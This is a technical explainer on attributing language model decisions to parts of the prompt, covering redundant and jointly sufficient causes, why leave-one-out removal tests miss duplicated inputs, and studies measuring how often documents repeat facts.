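# Redundant and jointly sufficient causes in language model decisions

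## What are redundant and jointly sufficient causes of a model's decision?

A language model is a program that takes a text (the prompt) and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Businesses and researchers use such models to reach or support decisions, such as whether to grant a refund, which treatment to suggest, or what figure a company reported. The prompt behind a decision usually has several parts, including the operator's standing instructions, documents a search system fetched, and the user's message. Context attribution is the attempt to find out which of those parts the output depended on.

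Redundant causes are parts of the prompt that can replace one another. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, but removing both changes it. For example, a shop may put its refund rule in its assistant's instructions and again on its website, or an annual report may show a figure in a chart and repeat it in the text. Jointly sufficient causes are parts that together produce the decision, whether or not any of them could do so alone. Both are common. The usual way to test a part is to delete it and see whether the decision changes, but a redundant part can fail that test even though it was, in a plain sense, enough reason for what the model did. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated the same problem outside computing.

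### The decision as a function of its inputs

Researchers in this field treat a model's behaviour as a mathematical function of the prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) writes this function as φ(τ₁, …, τₙ), where the τ's are the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) and φ might be the log-probability that the model produces a particular response. Single tokens are often too small to be of interest, so an experimenter can instead divide the prompt into *input units*, such as sentences, documents or instructions, and keep or remove each one whole. The part of the prompt that always stays in place is the *background*. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) divides the input this way for models that answer using retrieved documents. It tests the documents and keeps the question and instructions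 fixed.

Let N be the set of all units and S any subset of it. Then v(S) is the probability of the original decision when the prompt contains only the background and the units in S. So v(N) is the probability with the full prompt, and v(∅) is the probability with the background alone. Some studies use another measure instead of the probability, which is harmless as long as they state it.

Two simple experiments read off different values of v. The *removal test*, also known as leave-one-out, deletes one unit, keeps all the others, and compares v(N) with v(N without i). Its usual numerical form, which appears in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), is a difference of log-probabilities. With the fixed part of the prompt left out of the notation, it is

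sᵢ = log p(Y | C) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ),

where Y is the response, C the full context and cᵢ the unit under test. A large positive score means that the response becomes much less likely once the unit is gone. The *keep-only test* goes the other way. It deletes every unit except i and looks at v({i}).

Turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision requires a cut-off. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) counts a set of features as sufficient for a decision when the model's output on those features alone reaches a threshold τ. The definitions below use the same rule, so the decision "occurs" for a set of features S when v(S) ≥ τ.

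### An invented example: the refused refund

An online shop's assistant refuses a customer's refund. The case is fictitious, and its numbers are exact by stipulation. The prompt has three units besides the background, which consists of the customer's message and the general instructions for the assistant:

- A, a system instruction to refuse refunds after 30 days;
- B, a page from the shop's policy, fetched by a search system, with the same rule;
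- C, a record showing that the order is 45 days old.

The assistant refuses the refund when the prompt contains C and at least one of A and B. Otherwise it grants it, because without C it has no sign that the order is late, and without A or B it has no rule that makes 45 days too late. Each of the three units can be included or left out, which gives 2³ = 8 possible prompts.

| Units kept | A | B | C | v(S), probability of refusal | Decision |
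|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 0 | grant |
| {A} | yes | – | – | 0 | grant |
| {B} | – | yes | – | 0 | grant |
| {C} | – | – | yes | 0 | grant |
| {A, B} | yes | yes | – | 0 | grant |
| {A, C} | yes | – | yes | 1 | refuse |
| {B, C} | – | yes | yes | 1 | refuse |
| {A, B, C} | yes | yes | yes | 1 | refuse |

The removal test uses only the full prompt and the three rows with two units. The assistant still refuses when A is deleted, leaving {B, C}, or when B is deleted, leaving {A, C}. Only deleting C changes the result. Someone using this test alone would wrongly conclude that the age of the order caused the refusal and that the 30-day rule had nothing to do with it. The keep-only test is no better on its own, because no single unit produces a refusal.

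### Necessary units and sufficient sets

A unit is *necessary* when removing it from the full input changes the decision. In the linguistic puzzles in *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), for example, the solver has to work out an unfamiliar language from a handful of translated sentences. In a puzzle on Pali, only one sentence contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting that sentence makes two of the questions unanswerable. In a puzzle on Abawiri, one of the sentences can be deleted without making any question unanswerable, because the others contain the same information. Whether a unit is necessary therefore depends on the rest of the input, so a sentence that is necessary in one prompt could be unnecessary in another.

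A unit is *individually sufficient* when it produces the decision by itself, given the background. A set of units is *jointly sufficient* when its members together produce the decision. The full set N is always jointly sufficient, so the informative sets are the minimal ones. A *minimal sufficient set* stops being sufficient when any member is removed. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) formally defines these sets and notes that one input can have several, each a possible explanation of the same prediction.

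A sufficient set is "minimal" in the sense used above if it cannot lose a member and still be sufficient, even if a smaller sufficient set exists. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) apply the same ideas to a model's written reasoning steps. They call such a set "irreducible" and reserve "minimal core" for a sufficient set with the fewest possible members. If {P, Q} and {R, S, T} are each sufficient and neither can lose a member, both are minimal sufficient sets, but only {P, Q} is a minimal core.

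The counterpart of a sufficient set is a *minimal flip set*, a set of units whose removal from the full input changes the decision, but only if all of them are removed. Carter and colleagues note that units whose omission flips a decision still depend heavily on the rest of the input, whereas a sufficient set produces the decision even when the rest is masked.

In the refund example, {A, C} is a minimal sufficient set because the assistant refuses the refund with only those two units and grants it if either is removed. {B, C} is the other minimal sufficient set, for the same reason. {A, B, C} is sufficient but not minimal, since either A or B can be removed without changing the decision. The minimal flip sets are {C} and {A, B}. Deleting both A and B leaves no rule to apply to the order record, and putting either back restores the refusal. Deleting A and C also flips the decision, but {A,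 C} is not a minimal flip set because deleting C alone is enough.

Rorseth and colleagues use a stricter notion than the keep-only test. Their "retention rule" for a set of documents holds only if the output has the property in question for that set and for every larger set containing it. The two notions agree on the refund table because adding a unit never undoes a refusal. In a prompt where one document can cancel another's effect, a set might pass the keep-only test, but the output could lose the property when another document is added back.

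### Why the background decides whether a unit is enough

In the refund case, A and B are each sufficient for refusal when C is treated as background. When C is tested too, neither is sufficient alone, because v({A}) and v({B}) are both 0. If the experimenter keeps C, the order record, in place and tests only A and B, the two statements of the rule, four rows of the table remain. The model refuses with A, with B, and with both, but not when both are absent, so each statement is sufficient and neither is necessary. The model and the prompt are the same in both analyses, and only the choice of which units to test has changed.

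The result also depends on which parts of the prompt are treated as background. Many studies test the retrieved documents and leave the system instructions alone, which here would put A in the background. C is then sufficient by itself, and B makes no difference in any row, even though the policy page would have kept the refusal in place if the system instruction had been removed. A claim that a unit "was sufficient" or "did not matter" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background. That background also includes whatever the model learned in training, which no deletion from the prompt can remove. *Cited but Unused* (2026) mentions the model's memory as one reason why deleting a source can have little effect.

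### Five patterns

Several arrangements of inputs go by the name of redundancy, or get confused with it.

**Copies.** *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about an opinion survey whose answer, 92 per cent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7 of the document, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Masking the first chart leaves the answer available in three other places, so a region of a document can be "sufficient yet unnecessary". Copies may differ in wording. The paper calls a copy strict if it gives the same entity and the same value ("92%" and "fully 92%") and loose if it supports the same conclusion less exactly ("about a third" for 33 per cent). A and B in the refund example are copies of one rule.

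**Different reasons for the same decision.** Camburu builds a toy program that scores the taste of a beer from a written review. Each favourable word near "taste" has a value, and the program takes the highest. In "Tastes good, refreshing." the words "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6, so removing either one leaves the score at 0.6. This has the same structure as the refund case, with "Tastes" in the role of C, but the two words describe different merits. The difference between separate reasons and copies matters in practice. Suppose the shop also refuses refunds on sale items, and the late order was a sale item. If the shop extends its window to 60 days, A and B become false together, but the sale-item rule still blocks the refund.

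Some units are sufficient only together. For example, a question about a ratio requires both a numerator and a denominator, so if the document gives them in different places, neither place is enough to answer it. Yuan and colleagues call regions that support a fact only jointly a "combination" and distinguish them from copies. In the refund example, A and C are needed together once B is removed.

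A decision can depend on a threshold. For example, a filter might block a message when at least two of three warning signs are present. If a message has all three, removing any one sign still leaves two, so the message is still blocked. Keeping only one sign isn't enough to block it. Neither removing a sign nor keeping it alone reveals its effect, even though the three signs are the whole reason for the decision.

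In **preemption**, one cause produces the outcome, and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks strike together and each would have been enough to shatter it, the case is one of *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's. Camburu gives a textual example, a program that scores film reviews by a priority rule. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice." scores 0.7 because of "nice", and "good" has no effect. If "nice" is deleted, the score drops to 0.6 because of "good", so a user who checks only whether the score is positive sees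 no change.

The following table shows the test results for each pattern. P, Q and R are the units, and everything else is background. The outcome is a yes-or-no decision, and for the film review, "yes" means a positive score.

| Pattern | Remove one unit | Keep only one unit | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies P, Q | decision stays | decision occurs | {P}, {Q} | {P, Q} |
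| Different reasons P, Q | decision stays | decision occurs | {P}, {Q} | {P, Q} |
| P and Q needed together | decision changes | decision does not occur | {P, Q} | {P}, {Q} |
| Any two of P, Q, R | decision stays | decision does not occur | {P, Q}, {P, R}, {Q, R} | {P, Q}, {P, R}, {Q, R} |
| Preemption, P ahead of Q | decision stays | decision occurs | {P}, {Q} | {P, Q} |

Copies, different reasons and preemption have identical rows, and further deletions can't separate them because the rows already give every value of v. Reading the units shows whether they make the same statement, but whether one of them was idle depends on what happened inside the program. We can check that in Camburu's toy by reading its rule, but we can't read a language model's rule in the same way.

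### Two meanings of "jointly sufficient"

Writers often call two causes "jointly sufficient" when they mean that each was sufficient alone. The mistake is easy to make because the statement is usually true. If, with C in the background, A alone produces the refusal, B alone produces it, and A and B together produce it, then A and B are jointly sufficient. But two causes can also be jointly sufficient when neither is sufficient alone, just as the numerator and denominator of a ratio together determine its value. The sentence "A and B were sufficient" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that each was sufficient or that the pair was.

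*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) addresses the ambiguity explicitly by specifying that a "sufficient set" of worked examples in a prompt is sufficient as a collection. In its illustration, a model does not know that Bake Street is in the United Kingdom, and neither of two examples alone gets it to the right answer. Epidemiologists call each member of such a set a component cause, meaning that it contributes to a disease but brings it about only together with others.

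Using these terms strictly avoids confusion. "Individually sufficient" describes a unit that can produce the decision alone, while "jointly sufficient" describes a set, whether or not any of its members could do so alone. Two units that can each produce the decision are best called individually sufficient and redundant. If a minimal sufficient set has two or more members, none of them is sufficient without the others.

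### Choices behind every result

A table like the one for the refund depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods that delete parts of an input, sorts these methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the effect. For language models, the results also depend on how the experimenter divides the text into parts and handles randomness.

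A finding of redundancy under one division of the input into units may not hold under another, even if neither division is wrong. If the experimenter treats A and B as one unit, "the refund rule", removing that unit changes the decision, and the test no longer shows that A and B are redundant. If the search system delivers the policy page and the order record as one document, B and C form a single unit. That document is both necessary and individually sufficient, so A seems irrelevant. A finer division can also create dependence. If C is split into a sentence with the order date and a sentence with today's date, each sentence contributes to the decision only when the other is present.

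One can simply delete a unit of text, but models that expect a fixed number of inputs need a replacement for whatever is removed. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) notes that there is no single way to choose it. Carter and colleagues use the feature's average value. They found that this had roughly the same effect as drawing random values from the data, while zeros appeared to carry more information of their own and moved the predictions more. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) defines a set of features as sufficient if the classification stays the same with high probability when the other features are drawn at random.

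Deleting text also has side effects. Camburu's beer program links each favourable word to the nearest mention of an aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." it links the second "amazing" to the smell. Masking the word "smell" makes the program link that "amazing" to "Tastes" instead. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" then pass a test of sufficiency for the taste score, although the program did not use that pair to score taste in the full sentence. In the refund example, an experimenter might replace A with "grant all refunds" instead of deleting it. The new instruction would conflict with the policy page, so the experiment would test how the model resolves conflicts and provide little evidence about whether A was redundant.

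Whether a unit counts as redundant can depend on which outcome is measured. Chowdhury and Manocha distinguish sets that preserve the model's final answer from sets that preserve its whole probability distribution to within a tolerance ε, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose that in a variant of the refund case, the probability of refusal is 0.99 with both statements of the rule, 0.95 with either one, and 0.02 with neither. Deleting A doesn't change the final answer, but it lowers the log-probability of refusal by log(0.99/0.95), about 0.04, compared with 3.9 for deleting both. Mueller expects effects inside neural networks often to be additive in this way, with each cause leaving some measurable trace, and he thinks it is unclear in which settings a cause's effect would vanish altogether. He is writing about a network's internal components, so his point applies to passages of text only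 by analogy.

Experimenters cannot always choose which outcome to explain. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's interface typically do not provide the likelihoods that the standard removal test needs, so an experimenter has to work with the models' answers. Some outcomes also have no informative explanation of this form. If the background alone yields the decision, the empty set is sufficient. The method of Carter and colleagues then returns nothing, and they describe the result as a sort of default decision. For example, the shop assistant grants requests by default, so its refusal can be explained in terms of A, B and C, but there is no such explanation for why it grants a request when the prompt contains no order record for the customer.

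Language models commonly pick words at random in proportion to their computed probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a refund on another. Rorseth and colleagues warn that this randomness can compromise reproducibility when a second model judges the output. An experimenter can make the model always choose the most probable word, but users may never see the model in that setting. Alternatively, the experimenter can run each prompt many times and treat v(S) as an estimated rate.

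Redundancy makes the estimate harder than usual because the claim is that nothing changed. If a model refuses in 90 per cent of runs, 20 runs give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 7 percentage points, so a true drop of 5 points would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two prompts to 2.5 points takes about 290 runs of each prompt, or about 2,300 runs for all eight rows of the refund table.

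## Why does removing one input at a time miss inputs that are each enough, and how often does this happen?

In the refund example, the removal test gives A a score, measured in probability, of v({A, B, C}) − v({B, C}) = 1 − 1 = 0. B also scores 0, and C scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores sum to 1, which happens to equal the difference between the full prompt and the background alone. An analyst who checked the sum against the full effect would therefore have no reason to suspect that the explanation was missing the 30-day rule.

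The system instruction (A) scores 0 because the comparison leaves the rule (B) in place, and A adds nothing to a prompt that already contains B. A prompt with n units has 2ⁿ versions, but the test covers only n + 1 of them, the full prompt and each version with one unit deleted. For ten units, that is 11 of 1,024 versions. The test can find a minimal flip set with one member, such as {C}, but never one with two, such as {A, B}.

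### Leave-one-out scores in practice

*Cited but Unused* describes measuring the drop in likelihood after a deletion as the dominant approach to context attribution. Its main drawback is usually taken to be the amount of computation it needs, which *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) aims to reduce. Exact scoring runs the model once on the full context and once more for every piece of text under test, so on a long document it can take far more computation than generating the answer did. AttriBoT reuses the computation for the text that precedes each deletion, which saves about half the arithmetic. It can also use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one, and score whole paragraphs before it scores sentences. Together, these shortcuts make scoring more than 300 times faster than the exact method. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia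 articles, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version.

Liu and colleagues judged each shortcut by how well it recovered the pieces of text with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. A perfect shortcut would therefore give A and B the same zeros that exact leave-one-out gives them. Scoring paragraphs first can make this worse, because the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring paragraphs, for instance two out of ten, and then scores the sentences inside them. If two paragraphs each state the deciding fact, both may score near zero and be dropped before their sentences are scored. If both statements are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores high, but each of the two sentences then scores near zero.

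Later work still uses this method and can mistake a score of zero for evidence that the model already knew the information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends AttriBoT's score to decide whether support for a response came from the prompt or from the model's training. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and labels a unit as knowledge from training if its share is below 1/k, where k is the number of units. In the refund example, the shares are 0, 0 and 1, so the rule would label A and B as knowledge from training because both fall below 1/3. Yet the assistant grants the refund when both are absent. When an answer depends on a single fact that the prompt gives twice, every score can be zero, and the procedure then labels the whole context as knowledge from training.

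### Probability, log-odds and the claim that effects add up

The refund table contains only zeros and ones. A real model gives probabilities in between, so whether a removal appears to matter depends on whether we measure the change in probability or in log-odds. The *log-odds* of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half and has no upper or lower limit. When p is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds can change p very little.

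Suppose C stays in the background and the log-odds of refusal are −2 + 4a + 4b, where a is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for B.

| Statements of the rule in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of refusal | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| one | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

Removing either statement A or statement B from the full prompt lowers the log-odds by 4 but the probability by only 0.12. Removing the other as well lowers the log-odds by another 4 and the probability by another 0.76. With a cut-off of 0.5, either statement is sufficient and neither is necessary, so A and B are redundant by definition, even though each has the same effect on the log-odds whether or not the other is present.

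AttriBoT's log-probability score has the same problem, giving about 0.12 for the first removal and 2.0 for the second. This happens because log p equals the log-odds plus log(1 − p). When a response is improbable, log(1 − p) is close to zero and the score follows the log-odds. When the model is almost certain to give the response, as it tends to be with two sufficient inputs, the score flattens out just as the probability does.

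In the example above, the effects of the two statements add exactly, but the removal test still misses both if the analyst looks only at the decision. Larger effects make a removal even harder to detect from the decision. With log-odds of −10 + 20a + 20b, removing one statement lowers the log-odds by 20, but the assistant would still refuse in all but about one run in 22,000, and no ordinary number of runs would detect that. An analyst who could read the log-odds would have noticed both A and B. This supports the objection that no cause is invisible if effects in these models add up, because every removal then leaves a trace. Liu and colleagues supply some evidence that effects do add up. In HotpotQA, they compared the drop from deleting a whole paragraph with the sum of the drops from deleting its sentences one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.97.

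Scale also affects how the total credit changes when a copy is added. If the prompt states the rule only once, removing that statement lowers the probability by 0.76 and the log-odds by 4. With two statements, the probability scores sum to 0.23 and the log-odds scores to 8, so the total falls in probability and doubles in log-odds. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* warns that duplication can inflate credit in removal-based methods because each copy is another piece to remove. One would expect this inflation if the copies' effects add up on the scale in use, but the opposite happens in the refund table.

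The effects of two copies of a statement may not add in log-odds. A model could have log-odds of −2 with neither statement, 2 with either one, and still 2 with both, as if it only checked whether the rule was present. Removing one of the two statements would then have no effect on any scale. An additive model would instead have log-odds of 6 with both. The two models differ in their interaction, which is the log-odds with both statements, minus the log-odds with A alone, minus the log-odds with B alone, plus the log-odds with neither. It is 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the additive model and 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4 for the model that only checks for the rule.

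The correlation of 0.97 doesn't show which description is correct. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, deleting either paragraph, or any sentence in it, has little effect. Both quantities are then near zero, so they agree. Copies within one paragraph would make the quantities differ, but a few such paragraphs among many would hardly lower the correlation.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for the log-odds scale in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges that displayed a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured the probability that its next yes-or-no answer fitted that personality. As they added examples, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. They also pushed the model towards the personality by steering, which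 means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. A formula that adds the effects of examples and steering in log-odds predicted probabilities not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the examples were different statements rather than repeats of one, and in the formula their combined effect grows more slowly than their number. The result therefore supports the curve in the refund example more than it supports adding a full 4 for each copy.

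In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) tested whether deleting a supporting sentence has a detectable effect when the answer stays the same. They deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, an equally long non-supporting sentence from the same paragraph. Among the pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, the original answer's likelihood fell further for the supporting sentence in 53.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A score of AttriBoT's type could therefore barely distinguish the two deletions.

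The paper's own measure is one minus the correlation between the model's scores for every word fragment in its vocabulary before and after the deletion. It was larger for the supporting sentence in 82.7 per cent of pairs, and ignoring the 1,000 most probable fragments made almost no difference. So the deletions did change the scores, but mostly for answers the models would almost never give. The models were fairly small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the annotators' labels do not identify which deleted sentences had copies.

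### Gradients at the full input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Gradients take less compute than deleting each unit in turn, because one pass backwards through the network gives the gradients for all of them. In the refund example with log-odds of −2 + 4a + 4b, if a and b are treated as continuous, the probability p has a gradient of 4p(1 − p) for each statement. With both present, this is 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. Yet removing one statement lowers the probability by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.88. The gradient is tiny because the probability curve is nearly flat at the full input, although the gradient of the log-odds is 4 everywhere.

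This failure is called *saturation*. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output, and both gradients are zero.

Gradients can also miss a cause when no other input could produce the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with one input, where adding the input raises the output by 0.993 but the gradient at the end point is only 0.034. The removal test would easily find this cause. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an empty input to the full one. Along the straight path in the refund example, each statement receives 0.44, half of the total change of 0.88. However, this method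 has to evaluate the model on partly present statements, which don't correspond to any possible text.

### Does repeating a fact change the answer?

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested how repetition affects the answers of models that work from retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their questions concern invented events, so a model cannot know the answers from training. Without any documents, the four models tested, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered 2 to 4 per cent of the questions correctly. Each of the 1,900 questions came with documents from five genres: news, social media, corporate material, encyclopedia entries and blogs. GPT-4o had already answered the question correctly from each of these documents alone.

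The models received one to five documents. In one condition these were exact copies of a single document, in another they were a language model's paraphrases of it, and in a third each came from a different genre. A separate model judged whether the answers were correct. Llama-3.1-8B's shares of correct answers were as follows.

| Number of documents | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Different genres |
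|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.878 |

The column for exact copies shows the effect of removing copies when read from the second row upwards. Deleting one of two copies changes accuracy from 0.719 to 0.726, and deleting both lowers it to 0.021. The other models behaved similarly, with a few small exceptions. The 1-billion-parameter model gained 3 to 4 points from two or three copies, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost about 3 points with five. Paraphrases helped the smallest model by a similar amount and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model with two or three documents.

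These results count against a simple version of the additive view. Llama-3.1-8B got more than a quarter of the questions wrong with one document, so it had plenty of room to improve. If a second copy had raised the log-odds of the correct answer on every question, the model should have gone from wrong to right on some of the close ones. But a copy might instead strengthen whichever answer the model was already going to give, which would change the probabilities but not the accuracy. Ross and colleagues report correctness rather than probability, so their results don't rule this out.

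Documents from different genres improved every model, by 11 to 24 points at five documents. Ross and colleagues attribute this to diversity itself. They repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on 252 questions whose documents never state the answer in its expected wording, and accuracy still rose from 0.417 to 0.647. But a large part of the gain could come from including one document that the model can use easily. A single encyclopedia entry gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 0.846, close to the 0.878 it reached with all five genres, and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with the entry alone (0.824) than with all five (0.801). This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of questions. A document that was enough for GPT-4o was often not enough for a smaller model, so whether two sources are redundant depends on the model as well as on what the sources state.

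### How often documents repeat a fact

In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues published an audit of two benchmarks that ask questions about long documents with charts and tables. Both record where the evidence for each answer is, a location researchers call the gold. The audit covers 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, which gives gold pages within whole documents, and 200 from MMDocRAG, which gives 15 candidate passages and images for each question and marks some of them as gold.

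The annotator was Claude, a language model, following written instructions. For each question, it listed the separate facts needed to derive the answer. It checked the gold location and then searched for other regions that establish the same fact by themselves. In MMLongBench-Doc, it searched the entire document for matching words and numbers, read the surrounding passages, and looked at page images where necessary. Yuan and colleagues used 60 of the MMLongBench-Doc questions to settle the procedure and kept the other 160 as a test sample.

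In the test sample, 19.5 per cent of the 154 questions to which the procedure applied had a strict copy of a required fact outside the gold items (95 per cent interval 14.0 to 26.4). In MMDocRAG, a candidate outside the gold items could supply a required fact by itself in 28.1 per cent of questions. This rate is probably higher because a search system chose the candidates for their relevance, and passages relevant to the same question tend to repeat one another. If copies among the gold items are included, 52 per cent of the MMDocRAG questions had a fact with at least two supporting candidates.

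Two people then independently checked 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had marked half of them as having copies and half as having none. The reviewers agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). They confirmed all 15 of Claude's positive labels in MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 in MMDocRAG, where they judged the other two to be loose copies. In each benchmark, both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had marked as having none. The audit's corrected rate is rc + (1 − r)m, where r is the original rate, c is the share of positive labels that the reviewers confirmed, and m is the share of negative labels in which they found a copy. For MMLongBench-Doc, that gives 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 0.133, or about 30 per cent. The corrected rates are 30 to 33 per cent for MMLongBench-Doc and 34 to 36 per cent for MMDocRAG, depending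 on how the reviewers' findings are counted.

The correction is uncertain because m is estimated from only 15 questions per benchmark. Its interval runs from about 4 to 38 per cent, which would put the corrected MMLongBench-Doc rate between 22 and 50 per cent. Yuan and colleagues treat the corrected rates as indicative only. The 60 questions from the preparatory stage had a much higher rate, 42.6 per cent, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their early labelling may have been more generous or that the documents differed.

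How often questions have copies depends heavily on the type of document. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had copies, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorial slides. Financial reports give the same figure in several statements and again in a summary. In about half of the test questions with copies, one version was visual and the other was text, usually a sentence repeating a value from a chart. Searching only for identical wording would therefore miss many copies.

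Lei and Liu's experiments give a second, much higher figure for how often removing an input has no effect. In 63 to 78 per cent of pairs in their development data, neither deleting a supporting sentence nor separately deleting its control changed the answer. Copies of the deleted information can't explain every unchanged answer, because in 751 of their later pairs with unchanged answers, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity linking the question to it. The models could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of those pairs. An answer may stay the same because other clues support it or because the model was guessing all along, so an unchanged answer alone is weak evidence for a second sufficient input.

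### Masking one copy and masking all of them

Yuan and colleagues also tested how often copies make the removal test misleading. They selected 59 facts with copies and 98 control facts whose identifying words or numbers seemed to occur only in the gold region. The main experiment used 56 of the facts with copies and all of the controls. For each fact, they gave the models six pages, which included the gold region, any copies and some distracting pages. They compared the models' answers after masking nothing, the gold region, only the copies, all known instances, or random lines of the same total area. Three models read images of the pages, with grey boxes over the masked regions. A fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text, with a placeholder in place of the masked lines.

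The table covers questions that each model answered correctly with nothing masked. The last column gives the share of answers that stayed correct when only the gold was masked but became wrong when every known instance was masked.

| Model | Questions with copies | Correct with gold masked | Correct with all masked | Survived the first mask, failed the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
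| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of these answers, hiding one region has no effect, so the region appears unnecessary, but hiding every instance of the fact changes the answer. Random masks changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers. Some answers did not change even under the full mask because the value was still visible in a logo or picture.

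The intervals are wide because there are only 25 to 32 questions per model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the interval around 40.6 runs from 22.6 to 59.4. The masking is also not validated for two of the four models, by the experiment's own check. If masking works, a control answer should usually fail once its only source is hidden. Before running the experiment, Yuan and colleagues set a limit of 20 per cent on the share of controls that could survive masking, excluding those a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0 per cent) and the text model (11.6 per cent) met the limit, but InternVL3 (20.4 per cent) and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4 per cent) did not.

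Reading the surviving controls showed that the fact was still somewhere on the pages in 8 of 11 cases for InternVL3 and 14 of 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These cases should not inflate the main result, since an answer that survives both masks cannot add to the last column. A further check used only the inputs from the test sample and found effects of 40 to 55 per cent. However, it had just 10 to 14 questions per model, and only the text model passed the validity check on that sample.

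If 20 to 33 per cent of questions have a copy, and 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers to those questions show this pattern, testing one region at a time would miss the fact behind roughly 8 to 18 per cent of correct answers. This estimate assumes the copy is in the prompt and the selected questions are typical. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a standard keyword search placed both the gold page and a copy among its top five results.

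Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a masking experiment might seem to answer:

- Is this region necessary? Masking that region alone answers this. In the refund example, A is not necessary.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Answering this requires masking every instance of the fact, which they call set-level masking. Deleting A and B together turns the refusal into a refund, so the decision depends on the 30-day rule.
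- Which copy did the model use? No combination of masks answers this. The text model kept 76 per cent of its correct answers when only the gold was hidden and also 76 per cent when only the copies were hidden, which is what one would expect whichever copy it had used with both in view.

A zero on the removal test correctly shows that an input was not necessary, but it does not settle other questions, such as whether a claim came from that input. *Cited but Unused* tested how well leave-one-out scores identify whether a claim came from a particular passage. Across six models, their AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a true case above a false one, was 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes these low scores to redundant evidence, which keeps the drop from removing a passage small whichever source the claim came from.

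Methods that delete several regions at once do better, but still give a copied fact a low rank. Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite to the text model's inputs. ContextCite fits a simple linear model to the effects of many random deletions. For copied facts, the gold block scored about a third of what it scored for control facts, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All instances of a copied fact together scored about as much as the single gold block did for controls, so the method had divided the credit among them. The rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 random deletions, so only the averages are informative.

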